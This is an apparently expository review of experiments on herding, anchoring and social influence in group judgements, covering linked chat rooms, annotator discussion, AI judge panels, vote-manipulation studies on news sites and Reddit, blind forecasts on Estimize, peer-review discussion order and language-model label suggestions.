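In the older system, an "artificial swarm", each user controls a magnet on the screen and pulls a shared puck towards one of several options. Hundreds of people can pull at once, and an algorithm infers from their movements how strongly each one feels. The users exchange signals but do not give reasons. The newer system, Thinkscape, divides a large group into chat rooms of about five people. A language model in each room summarises the conversation and repeats its main points in a neighbouring room, in the first person, as if it were a participant. This lets an argument travel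 through the whole group without anyone having to follow hundreds of people.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested the chat platform Thinkscape by asking 241 people to estimate the number of gumballs in a photographed jar, choosing from ten options. The participants answered individually in a survey and also discussed the options for four minutes in 47 linked chat rooms. Software measured the support for each option during the discussion and calculated a weighted average. Individual survey answers were off by 55% on average, the mean of those answers by 25%, and the chat's estimate by 12%.

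This is one group's estimate of one jar. The paper's summary describes the chat as significantly more accurate than both the average individual and the survey mean, but the only test in the results compares it with the average individual. The survey mean also beat the average individual easily. The final number also depends on how the software turns conversation into weights. Each earlier study that Rosenberg and colleagues cite in support of their systems, including work with doctors at Stanford and with financial traders, was written or co-written by at least one of the three. A convincing test would use many questions and be run by people outside the company.

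Such a test should also compare linked rooms with separate ones, because linking may do harm. The averages in Buenos Aires improved partly because each group made its own mistakes. If a persuasive error can spread between rooms, the groups' answers become correlated, which limits the gain from averaging them. Rosenberg and colleagues argue that their design limits social influence because each person hears from only a few others. But the models pass on the leading choices in a room, so a minority's objection may never reach the other rooms, and people there may mistake a repeated argument for a new one. Links could still help if they spread good arguments faster than bad ones, but results from a single jar can't establish whether they do.

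### Annotators who work in pairs

People usually do labelling work alone, in small tasks. Ho and Yin (2018), in *Working in Pairs*, let workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk talk about three such tasks: telling Siberian huskies from malamutes in photographs, reading licence plates and transcribing short recordings. Between 250 and 388 workers did each task. Both members of a pair first answered independently, then saw each other's answers and chatted for two minutes, and then gave final answers. Workers earned a bonus for each correct final answer.

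Error fell significantly on all three tasks, compared both with the pairs' own blind answers and with workers who had no partner. For the dogs, this means that correct workers persuaded mistaken ones more often than the reverse, though some people were talked out of correct answers. Agreement alone would not have reduced error. Suppose each worker is right 70% of the time. Both members of a pair are then right in 49% of cases, and they disagree in 42%. If disagreeing workers settled on either answer at random, accuracy would stay at 70%. It would rise to 91% if the correct partner always won.

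The majority vote also improved. Without discussion, it gave the wrong breed for about 20% of the photographs, and collecting more labels did not help. With discussion, it was wrong for about 10%. As in Buenos Aires, talking reduced an error that many people shared. The workers could point to a table of distinguishing features, which probably made it easier to show a partner the right answer. However, pairs also improved on the other two tasks, which came without instructions.

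Knowing that a partner was waiting may have made people try harder. Before the chat, workers with a partner spent 21 seconds on each dog, compared with 16 for those without, but their blind answers were significantly better only for the recordings. Ho and Yin therefore attribute most of the gain to the conversations. However, they did not test workers who saw a partner's answer without chatting, so some of the gain may come from seeing the answer. When the same workers later labelled alone, they were no more accurate than workers who had never had a partner.

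### Disagreements that discussion cannot settle

Some labels, such as a dog's breed, have a correct answer whatever annotators think, but many do not. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) studied workers who discussed how to classify texts. One task, identifying the relations that sentences describe, had correct answers, while the other, deciding whether a text was sarcastic, was ambiguous. The researchers wanted to know when workers could settle a disagreement, so they also treated unresolved cases as findings. Whether workers settled a case depended on how much they disagreed at first and why, and on how much and how well they discussed it.

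A note by the University of Waterloo on this work lists fuzzy definitions, missing context and imprecise questions among the reasons why annotators disagree. Discussion affects each of these differently. If one annotator knows context that another lacks, a sentence may be enough to settle the disagreement. If the definition is fuzzy, two annotators can agree on a reading, but the next pair may agree on a different one. The labels will then look consistent within pairs while the instructions stay unclear, so the collector learns more from the original disagreement than from the agreed labels.

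Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that discussion can increase accuracy and that the verbal exchange matters. For sarcasm, though, greater agreement is not evidence of greater accuracy, because nobody can say whether annotators who gave in to the majority had been wrong.

Discussion is also slow. Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, point out that some of these workers spent as much as four hours labelling and discussing ten items. Khadar and colleagues replaced the human partner with a language model that gives annotators Socratic questions about their reasons and never shows them another person's answer. Annotators therefore don't have to wait for a partner and can't pressure one another.

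Khadar and colleagues had participants discuss the same two tasks with a model. Afterwards, 64.8% of labels on the relation task were correct, compared with 48.9% after discussion between people. They found no difference on the sarcasm task. After talking to the model, 28% of participants became more confident, while discussion between people had not changed confidence.

The figures for human discussion come from data that Schaekermann and colleagues published in 2018. Khadar and colleagues did not randomly assign people to a human partner or a model, so differences between the 2018 workers and those recruited years later could explain part of the gap. A new experiment with both kinds of partner would be needed to measure how much.

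The model could also bias all the annotators in the same way, since it asked questions, negotiated the boundaries between categories, and signalled when an annotator had deliberated enough. If its questions favour one reading of the instructions, the annotators' labels would be correlated even though none of them had seen another's answer. Comparing annotators with one another would not reveal this bias, but comparing their labels with labels given before the dialogue could.

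### Who gives way and who speaks first

A lone dissenter in a larger group faces more pressure than someone who disagrees with a single partner. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied lone dissenters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with both people and AI models as judges. Two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 debated two opposing statements about little-known developments in science and technology, and the judges had to decide which was true.

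Some of the human judges also discussed the debate in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator. Before reading the debate, 52.0% of them chose the true statement, compared with 63.0% after reading it and 62.2% after discussing it. Discussion may have added little because they had all read the same arguments. Carro and colleagues report that voting without discussion brought the largest gain, from 43.1% to 62.5%, but the voting groups started lower. Voting and discussion were almost equally accurate in the end, and voting takes less time.

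With AI judges, the researchers could create minorities deliberately. They instructed two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold one belief about the topic and a third to hold the opposite. During discussion, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time and those in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, these rates were 53.8% and 5.1%, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop in accuracy came from panels in which two of the three judges had started with the true belief.

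Correct dissenters gave way more often than mistaken ones (25.8% against 17.7%), but the difference was not significant once the researchers allowed for confidence. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models did better, with accuracy rising from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion and mistaken dissenters giving way more often than correct ones. These results apply mainly to developers who use panels of models as judges, because a model instructed to treat something false as true is a poor substitute for a stubborn person.

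Human groups can also follow whoever sounds most certain. To check whether the groups in Buenos Aires had done so, Navajas and colleagues calculated the answers that seven simple rules would have produced, including one that always adopts the most confident member's estimate. The groups' actual answers were more accurate than those from any of the rules. The groups must therefore have done something better than defer to one person, but confident members may still have had extra influence. The 100 students who repeated the procedure rated how much different methods had contributed, from 0 to 10. They gave "We shared arguments and reasoned together" an average of 7.7. Following whoever expressed the most confidence came second, at 6.0 to 6.9 depending on the question, well above averaging the estimates.

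Smaller rooms may keep talkative people from dominating a discussion. Rosenberg and colleagues cite their own experiment with groups of 48, in which the gap between the most and least vocal participants was 37% smaller in linked rooms than in one ordinary chat. The gap measures only how much people wrote, and someone who writes one confident message can still sway the group.

Speaking order is harder to control, because somebody has to speak first in an open conversation. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write each round at the same time, because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. The AI judges also wrote their comments simultaneously, then read the first round of comments in one order and the second in reverse. With three judges, the orders are 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1, so everyone's average position is second. A program can keep written comments simultaneous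 by holding them back until everyone has finished.

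## Field experiments on working rating, forecasting and peer-review systems

Rating sites, forecasting platforms and scientific conferences collect far more judgements than any laboratory, from people who have their own reasons for giving them. But researchers can't tell from these records alone how much one judgement influenced the next. A good comment attracts praise from both early and late readers, so their votes would agree even if nobody could see the count. Sinan Aral of MIT told MIT News that this makes it hard to distinguish the effect of high quality from that of social influence.

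In *The Problem With Online Ratings* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Aral describes a study in which three researchers asked 66 students to rate a music CD. The students' ratings formed a bell curve, but on Amazon the same CD had more than twice as many five-star ratings as ratings at any other level. The researchers concluded that people who buy a CD tend to like it already. Aral asked the researchers about their method and learned that the students, unlike Amazon reviewers, had not seen earlier ratings. Herding could therefore explain the difference just as well as the buyers' tastes.

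Random assignment separates the effect of earlier votes from the effect of a comment's quality. If researchers add a vote to randomly chosen comments, those comments are on average as good as the rest. Any difference in later votes must then come from the added vote or from chance, and with thousands of comments, chance can explain only small differences.

Not every platform allows such an experiment. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) instead uses instrumental variables, which it recommends where experiments would be unethical or too expensive. The analyst looks for something that could have affected the later votes only by changing the early ones, and measures only the part of the later votes that it explains. The result depends on this assumption, which the data can't fully confirm.

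### A single random vote

*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a five-month experiment covering 101,281 comments on a news site whose users vote one another's comments up or down. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, the researchers gave one up-vote to 4,049 new comments and one down-vote to 1,942, roughly matching the ratio of up-votes to down-votes that users cast themselves. They added no vote to the other 95,290.

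The added up-vote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average. The mean score on the site was 1.9, so the average gain was about half a point, but comments with the added up-vote were also 30% more likely than untouched ones to reach a score of 10. Aral concludes that when a site deletes a fake rating, it still keeps the real ratings that people gave after seeing it.

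The added down-vote had no lasting effect on average. It led more people to vote a comment down, but it led even more to vote it up, apparently because they thought the low score undeserved. This correction may not happen on sites where users don't know each other, because friends of a comment's writer were especially quick to defend it. The estimate for down-votes is also less precise than the one for up-votes, because it comes from half as many comments.

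### Changed opinions and higher turnout

On a site where most votes are positive, extra attention alone raises scores, so a higher score doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. Suppose 100 people read a comment and five of them vote, four up and one down, for a score of 3. If an early vote raises turnout by a fifth and the share of up-votes stays at 80%, the expected score is 3.6. The expected score would also be 3.6 if turnout stayed the same and the share of up-votes rose to 86%.

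In the experiment, added votes in either direction increased turnout. Muchnik and colleagues attribute the herding to a mixture of higher turnout, changed opinions and the site's general tendency towards up-votes. Taylor, in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains how they distinguished these causes. The researchers could follow the same users over many comments and see whether they voted up, voted down or didn't vote, so they could check whether an added up-vote mainly attracted people who usually vote up. They found little evidence of this, but the share of up-votes did change within groups of users.

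Aral writes that negative raters were becoming positive raters. Taylor more cautiously calls opinion change at least one significant component of the effect. Even that claim may be slightly too strong, because the experiment recorded votes, not beliefs.

### The same test on Reddit

Reddit users submit posts, comment on them and vote on both. For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), Glenski and Weninger added random votes to posts and comments on the site between September 2013 and January 2014, up to an hour after each appeared. They recorded the scores four days later and subtracted their own vote.

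| Experiment | Items | After one added up-vote | After one added down-vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | 101,281 | Final score 25% higher | No lasting effect on average |
| Glenski and Weninger, posts | 93,019 | Final score 11% higher | Final score 5% lower |
| Glenski and Weninger, comments | 96,486 | No significant change in the average | Final score 37% lower |

Reddit users did not correct the down-votes, which may have been because Reddit orders comments differently from the site in the earlier experiment. According to Glenski and Weninger, that site listed comments by age, so a vote changed the number next to a comment but not its place. Reddit ranks posts and comments by votes and by default shows only the top 200 comments under a post. In a long discussion, one down-vote may be enough to hide a comment from the people who would have corrected its score.

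Glenski and Weninger think that the added up-votes helped posts largely by making them more visible. If so, much of the 11% comes from a post's place on the page rather than from social influence in the strict sense. The second music experiment had the same problem. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* cites earlier research which found that social signals affect an item's popularity about half as much as its position and content do.

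Average scores on Reddit also depend heavily on a few items, because most posts end with a score of 2 or less while a handful reach the thousands. Posts with an added up-vote were 24.6% more likely than untouched posts to reach a score of 2,000. An added up-vote did not significantly raise the average score of comments, but rank-based tests, which a few very high scores can't dominate, did find a difference between these comments and untouched ones.

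The results for comments have a more serious weakness. Glenski and Weninger describe a procedure in which a comment was equally likely to get an up-vote, a down-vote or nothing. Each group should therefore contain about 32,160 comments, and chance would rarely change that by more than 400. The actual numbers were 35,704 with an up-vote, 31,830 with a down-vote and 28,952 with neither. Either the assignment was not equal, or comments dropped out of the data at different rates in the three groups. If they dropped out at different rates, the remaining comments might differ in quality between groups, which could explain part of the 37%. The groups of posts are about as equal in size as they should be, so the results for posts deserve more trust.

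A wrong signal can have lasting effects even where people lose money by following it. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, and the price is used as a public estimate of the event's probability. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, made trades that pushed the price up or down at random in 817 markets. Traders can profit by correcting a wrong price, yet the effects had only partly faded after 60 days. Markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of probability estimates were harder to move. The finding about outside estimates fits what the cascade models predict about public evidence.

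### Blind forecasts on Estimize

There is no correct score for a comment, so these experiments can't show whether influence made the scores less accurate. Earnings forecasts on Estimize can be checked, because users predict how much profit per share a company will announce for the quarter. The site averages their forecasts into a consensus. Until it switched to blind forecasts, users could look at the consensus and at other people's forecasts before making their own.

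Da and Huang first studied the site's ordinary records, which showed whether a user had viewed the page with the other forecasts for more than five seconds. For each of 2,127 earnings announcements, they averaged the forecasts of users who had looked separately from those of users who had not. The average from users who had not looked was more accurate for 59% of the announcements. But users chose whether to look, and those who knew little about a company may have been the most likely to do so.

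Da and Huang therefore persuaded Estimize to run an experiment in the second and third quarters of 2015. For randomly chosen stocks, the site hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen visitors until they had made their own. These blind visitors could still see the average forecast of Wall Street analysts. Da and Huang matched each blind forecast with the one made closest in time, within 24 hours, by someone who could see everything. They kept the 103 announcements that had at least 15 such pairs.

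People chose whether to make a forecast, so the forecasters in the two conditions might have differed even though what each person saw was decided at random. Da and Huang found no sign of this. About 27% of the forecasters in each group were finance professionals, and the two groups' past errors were similar.

The blind consensus was closer to the announced earnings in 62 of the 103 cases. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001, but a count of 62 doesn't support one that small. A fair coin comes up heads at least 62 times in 103 tosses about 2% of the time, or about 5% if equally lopsided results in the other direction count too. The announcements also aren't fully independent, because many users forecast several companies. The experiment is decent but not overwhelming evidence that blind collection helped.

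The researchers also tested each announcement separately by leaving out one user at a time and checking whether the same consensus still won. By this test, the blind consensus was significantly better 58 times and the other consensus 38 times. A test that produces a significant winner in 96 of 103 cases, in both directions, is too lenient. Leaving out one of 24 forecasts can show that no single person decided the result, but not that another 24 people would have produced the same result.

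Individual forecasts, by contrast, were closer to the truth by about a quarter of a cent per share when people could see the others' forecasts, and their standard deviation was about 11% lower. The identity for error and diversity implies that forecasts must become less diverse when individuals improve and the average gets worse.

### The same people before and after looking

As soon as someone had made a blind forecast, the site showed them everyone else's and let them revise their own. In a pilot with 13 companies, many people revised immediately. This part of the experiment is a revision round, with the advantage that the blind and revised averages come from the same people. The blind consensus was more accurate than the revised one for ten companies and less accurate for two, with one tie. Individual forecasts were more accurate after revision for ten companies, but they were less diverse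 for all twelve companies without a tie.

Da and Huang call these findings compelling, and Estimize changed its rules because of them. But most of the blind consensus's wins were small. For Apple, it missed by 7.44 cents per share and the revised consensus missed by 7.45. Nine of the ten wins were by half a cent or less, and all ten add up to 3.19 cents. The two losses add up to 3.22 cents, nearly all of it from Gilead, a drug company. The blind consensus therefore won more often, but its average absolute error was no smaller. Simoiu and colleagues found a similar difference between results measured by average rank and by average error.

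Such small differences are to be expected from a revision round, especially since anyone who left their forecast unchanged contributes the same figure to both averages. Da and Huang's estimated slope implies that those who did revise moved about 53% of the way to the existing consensus, which is further than the average in studies of advice.

People on Estimize may also herd less than people elsewhere. The site awards points for beating the Wall Street consensus, and rewards bold forecasts disproportionately when they are right. Da and Huang find that users on average give their own information more weight than Bayes' rule recommends. This makes individual forecasts less accurate but helps the Estimize consensus, because it then includes more private information.

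Da and Huang ranked users' influence by how often others viewed their pages, giving more weight to views from people whose own pages were often viewed. Influential users were no more accurate than the rest, but the final consensus tended to rise when they forecast above the current consensus and fall when they forecast below it. The final consensus became predictably less accurate when influential users were optimistic while the company's share price was falling. Influential users resemble the person at the centre of Becker and colleagues' star-shaped networks.

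### After Estimize switched

Da and Huang examined the effect of the November 2015 switch by comparing Estimize's consensus with that of Wall Street analysts for 1,641 stocks. The Estimize consensus was more accurate 56.7% of the time before the experiment and 64.1% after the switch. The improvement was largest for stocks with ten forecasts or fewer, at about nine percentage points. For stocks with more than 30 forecasts, it was about four points and not clearly distinguishable from chance.

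This comparison covers many more companies than the experiment, but it is weaker evidence about blind collection. All users switched at the same time, so no group that could still see others' forecasts remained for comparison. The site had been growing for years, and its users may have become more skilled or more varied. Wall Street's forecasts may also have become worse. Da and Huang reduced some of these risks by comparing the same stocks in the same quarter of the year and by checking that the gain did not come only from larger numbers of forecasts, but they can't rule out a trend that was already under way. They also give two end dates for the later period, February and October 2016. If it ended in February, the gain could more easily be luck, because the period would cover a single winter of announcements rather than a full year.

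A safer design would have switched a random half of the stocks and left the others unchanged for a year. Reddit missed a similar opportunity in 2013, when it let each community's moderators hide the scores of new comments for a set time, with the stated aim of reducing bandwagon voting. Moderators chose whether to use the option, so the communities that hid scores may already have differed from the others.

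### Who opens a discussion between reviewers

In peer review, experts judge whether a scientific paper should be published. At large computer science conferences, three or four reviewers first review and score each paper independently. The authors reply, and the reviewers then read one another's reviews and discuss the paper online. An area chair oversees the discussion and takes part in the final decision. If the first person to speak has too much influence, the decision could depend on which reviewer the area chair happens to ask to start.

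Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested for herding at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. They chose 1,544 papers that seemed close to the borderline and on which reviewers disagreed. For 755 of them, they asked the reviewer who gave the highest score to open the discussion, and for the other 789 they asked the reviewer who gave the lowest. The reviewers did not know about the experiment.

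If the researchers had asked only one reviewer per paper to contribute, an enthusiastic reviewer who might otherwise have stayed silent would have taken part in one group of papers, and a critical one in the other. The outcomes could then have differed even if the order of speaking had no effect. They therefore also asked the reviewer at the opposite extreme to contribute later. As a result, the same kinds of reviewers took part in both groups and only the order differed. The most positive reviewer opened 53% of discussions in the first group and 9% in the second.

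The conference accepted 21% of the papers for which an enthusiast spoke first and 25% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Herding would have led to more acceptances in the first group. The evidence from the scores is clearer. The average score rose by 0.01 points in both groups, on a scale from 1 to 6, and the data are hard to reconcile with a difference between the groups of more than about 0.04. Both the reviewers who opened the discussion and the other reviewers moved towards the average of the initial scores, and disagreement fell by about the same amount whoever spoke first.

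Acceptance is a less sensitive measure because some of the papers turned out not to be borderline, and no opening remark would have changed the decisions on them. Reviewers can also influence an area chair through what they write without changing their scores. Stelmakh and colleagues compared only the two extremes, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when a moderate reviewer opens the discussion.

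### Why the first speaker may not have mattered

The result seems to contradict older research on groups. Stelmakh and colleagues cite an experiment by McGuire and colleagues in which the first proposal predicted the group's decision better than the average of its members' earlier opinions did. But the members decided for themselves who would speak first, and people who volunteer may be more assertive and might have dominated the group whenever they spoke. In a 1992 experiment by Weisband, first speakers chosen at random had much less influence than those who volunteered. However, everyone knew the choice was random, so the others may have taken these speakers less seriously.

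The conference's procedure also gave an opening remark little chance to influence the other reviewers. Each reviewer had already written a detailed review and given a score, the kind of commitment that protected Deutsch and Gerard's students from group influence. By the time the discussion opened, reviewers could read all the reviews, so the first speaker mostly repeated an opinion that was already available to everyone. On Estimize or a news site, by contrast, an early answer was often new information to the people who saw it. Stelmakh and colleagues add that reviewing is an analytical task, which may make people rely less on the mental shortcuts that lead to bias.

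Reviewers can still influence one another. In an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues, 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores that supposedly came from other reviewers. The conference trial can't measure this kind of influence because it varied who spoke first, not whether reviewers saw the others' opinions. The fall in disagreement suggests that reviewers in the trial did influence one another. The unchanged mean isn't evidence against this, since the mean also stayed the same in the four reviewers' revision round.

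Convergence between reviewers does not necessarily improve their decisions. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a study by Hofer and colleagues in which pairs of reviewers discussed the quality of hospital care. Discussion increased agreement within each pair, but reviewers from different pairs agreed no more than before. If discussion had moved partners toward the right answer, agreement between different pairs should also have increased.

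### Anchoring on one's own first score

Collecting a blind answer first could have its own drawback, because people may cling to that answer when they later learn something important. At one large conference in 2016, fewer than 10% of reviews changed in score after the authors replied. Reviewers may have anchored on their first scores, or most replies may simply have been unconvincing.

*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment designed to separate these explanations. In it, 108 computer science researchers, most of them doctoral students, reviewed the same invented paper, whose main result was an animated graph. Half saw the whole animation, which showed a large improvement over existing methods, and the other half saw only its first frame, which showed almost none. After the second group had submitted their reviews, the experimenter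 pretended to discover a technical fault, showed them the working graph and let them revise. Because the fault was not the authors', the reviewers had no reason to punish the paper for it. Without anchoring, their revised scores should match those of the group that saw the full animation from the start.

| Average score | First frame only | Revised after the full graph | Full graph from the start |
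|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |

The revised scores did not differ significantly from those of the second group, and Liu and colleagues found no evidence of anchoring. This result is informative for the evaluation score, which concerns how well the paper's evidence supports its conclusions, because the frozen graph clearly lowered that score and the revisions made up the whole difference.

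The overall score provides much less evidence about anchoring. Before anyone revised, the two groups differed by only half a point, which was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.058), so the test would have found no significant anchoring even if every reviewer had kept their first overall score. The participants came from many parts of computer science and disagreed more than Liu and colleagues had expected, which made small effects hard to detect. Only 15 of the 54 reviewers who could revise their overall score did so, and the gap after revision was about a quarter of the original, which is consistent with either mild anchoring or none.

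The experiment also lacked the audience present at a conference, where the other reviewers and the area chair can see a reviewer's first score and the arguments for it. Each participant revised in a private video call with an experimenter who had just blamed the computer, so they could change a score without admitting a mistake. Liu and colleagues suggest that reviewers at a conference might defend their position to protect their image, as one would expect from Deutsch and Gerard's results with written answers.

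## Annotation experiments on suggested labels and item order

When reviewers revise their scores alone, their own first score is the only number that can anchor them. Annotators often work alone too, but even with blind collection, where they never see a colleague's answer, the previous item or a label already filled in by software can still anchor them.

### Labels suggested by a language model

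To save time, some teams have a language model suggest labels and ask people to check them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this on material with no single right answer. Its 410 annotators labelled excerpts from community conversations, 200 from New York about health and vaccine decisions during the pandemic and 200 from Boston about local problems. For each New York excerpt, annotators could choose any of 20 labels, such as "Getting back to normal". Five annotators labelled each excerpt, and the crowd's answer included every label that at least three of them chose.

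In the main experiment, which used the New York excerpts, each annotator worked in only one condition. One group saw no suggestions. Another saw a list of labels generated by GPT-4 under the heading "Suggested tags". For some annotators, the heading also identified the tags as AI-generated, and for others, the interface highlighted the suggested labels in advance.

The annotators adopted most of what the model suggested. The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the crowd also applied, depending on how many of the five had to agree:

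| Annotators who had to agree | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the different ways of showing the suggestions. Highlighting the labels in advance produced the most unanimous agreement. Telling people that the tags came from AI did not notably change how helpful they found the tags.

Individual annotators shifted less than the top row suggests, because a majority vote magnifies a shift they share. If each of five annotators has a 40% chance of choosing a label, the majority chooses it about 32% of the time. If a suggestion raises each annotator's chance to 60%, the majority chooses it about 68% of the time.

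GPT-4's suggestions did not save time. Annotators spent 54 seconds on a New York excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them. But those who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were, so the experiment can't show that suggestions slow people down. For the New York excerpts, annotators who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. They did no better on test questions, but the questions were so easy that only a serious lack of understanding would have shown up. The paper is inconsistent about whether confidence also rose for the Boston excerpts.

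### Scoring a model against its own suggestions

Developers often evaluate a model by comparing its labels with people's. Schroeder and colleagues did this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the correct labels and adds few wrong ones. GPT-4's labels scored 0.47 on average when compared with those of annotators who saw no suggestions, but the same labels scored 0.79 when compared with those of annotators who had seen them as a list of suggestions. When the researchers repeated the experiment with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model, its scores in these two comparisons were 0.44 and 0.79.

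The increase is not evidence of how good the models are, because each was scored against labels that its own suggestions had influenced. Using one model for the suggestions and testing another might not solve the problem. When Schroeder and colleagues used GPT-4's labels as the reference, Llama scored 0.62, compared with 0.44 against people's labels. The two models' labels resemble each other more than they resemble people's, so suggestions from one would probably raise the other's score too.

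Suggestions can also change what researchers conclude from the labels. Annotators without suggestions found four New York excerpts in which people based their vaccine decisions on data. Those who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19, so data went from the rarest motive to one of the more common ones.

The annotators may not have become less accurate. Someone with 20 labels to consider can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may be a useful reminder. The annotators may also have treated the model's label as evidence. To distinguish this reasonable trust from harmful anchoring, a study would need questions with known answers and suggestions that are sometimes wrong.

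### Checking figures from an AI

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used such questions in an experiment with 2,784 participants. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. Participants judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written all the suggested figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

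Everyone checked ten tables. For a random half of the participants, the first three suggestions were all correct, and for the rest they were all wrong. Only the last seven suggestions counted towards the results, and four of those were always wrong. The researchers also made a random half of the participants enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and offered a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, to a random half for being in the most accurate 10%.

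Accuracy was only 66% to 68%, and rejecting every suggestion without looking would have scored 57%. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of the figures copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke the reporting rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Human review may therefore remove the obvious errors and leave those that are hardest to find later.

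Beck and colleagues had no group that extracted the figures without suggestions, so we don't know how many participants would have made the same mistakes unaided. The 31% may reflect the difficulty of the rules more than anchoring on the AI's figure.

The quality of the first three suggestions had no significant effect on how people judged the other seven. This seems to contradict the idea that people quickly decide whether to trust a system, but participants may not have noticed how good the first suggestions were, since recognising errors was the difficult part of the task. The bonus did not improve accuracy either. It was small and went to only a tenth of the participants, but Tversky and Kahneman also found that paying for accuracy did not reduce anchoring.

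Participants who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. The paper's abstract mentions only the missed errors. Their accuracy was slightly higher in the simple comparison (68% against 66%) and no different in the regression. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject suggestions, whether right or wrong.

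Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or sex did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants completed a questionnaire about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

Whether scepticism improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong, and in this experiment it was wrong more than half the time. Suppose a sceptic rejects 75% of wrong suggestions and 35% of correct ones, while a more trusting person rejects 65% and 25%. If four of seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic is right 71% of the time and the trusting person 69%. If only 5% are wrong, the sceptic is right about 66% of the time and the trusting person about 75%. Before choosing sceptical annotators on the strength of this result, a collector would need to know the system's error rate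 and which kind of mistake does more harm.

### How one item affects the next

Even without suggestions, annotators may judge an item differently depending on what they rated just before it. A contrast effect occurs when a good item makes the next one look worse, or a bad item makes the next one look better. Assimilation is the opposite effect, in which the annotator anchors on the previous score, so a good item raises the next score.

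The table shows how a rater might score five translations out of 100 if each score shifted by a tenth of the difference in quality between that translation and the previous one. The score moves away from the previous translation's quality under contrast and towards it under assimilation.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged on its own | 90 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
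| Contrast | 90 | 46 | 50 | 17 | 53 |
| Assimilation | 90 | 54 | 50 | 23 | 47 |

The second, third and fifth translations are equally good, but they get different scores because of what came before them.

The gambler's fallacy mostly affects labels with few options. Someone who expects about half the translations to be acceptable may feel, after accepting three in a row, that a bad one is due. They then judge the next translation more strictly, even if the order is random.

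Contrast and the gambler's fallacy can be hard to tell apart, because both make an annotator less likely to repeat a label. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) reports that one annotator thought that, after several subjective texts in a row, they had begun looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as too objective. Either effect could explain this, and it is only one person's impression.

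Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for such effects in existing datasets with the equation

$$Y_t=\beta_0+\beta_1Y_{t-1}+\beta_2G_t+\eta.$$

Here $Y_t$ is the worker's score for the current item, $Y_{t-1}$ is their score for the previous one, $G_t$ is an expert's score for the current item, and $\eta$ is random error. If workers judge each item on its own, $\beta_1$ should be zero. A positive value indicates assimilation, and a negative value indicates contrast or the gambler's fallacy. For tasks with two options, the researchers used a version of the equation that predicts probabilities.

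On two such tasks, workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time tended to avoid giving the same answer twice in a row. When they decided which of two events happened first, the odds of choosing an answer were about 43% lower if they had chosen it for the previous item. When they decided whether one sentence follows from another, the odds were about 16% lower. Neither effect was significant among all workers, possibly because some gave the same answer to everything.

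The scores for machine translations showed assimilation instead. For reliable workers the effect was small ($\beta_1=0.030$), and it shrank from 0.044 in the first third of a batch of 100 to 0.015 in the last third. Mathur and colleagues suggest that workers need time to settle on how to use a 100-point scale. For workers whose scores had failed the quality checks, the effect was much larger (0.192) and did not fade.

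### Why a shared order does not average out

Averaging more workers only partly removed these effects, because everyone who rated a batch of translations saw them in the same order. With one worker per translation, translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. With 15 workers averaged, the difference was still 0.12. A fixed order makes workers' errors covary, as herding does, even when the workers never see one another's answers.

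The small coefficient for reliable workers probably understates the effect. Mathur and colleagues had no expert scores for the translations, so they instead used the average score from at least 15 reliable workers. Those workers had seen the same order, so this average contains part of the shared error.

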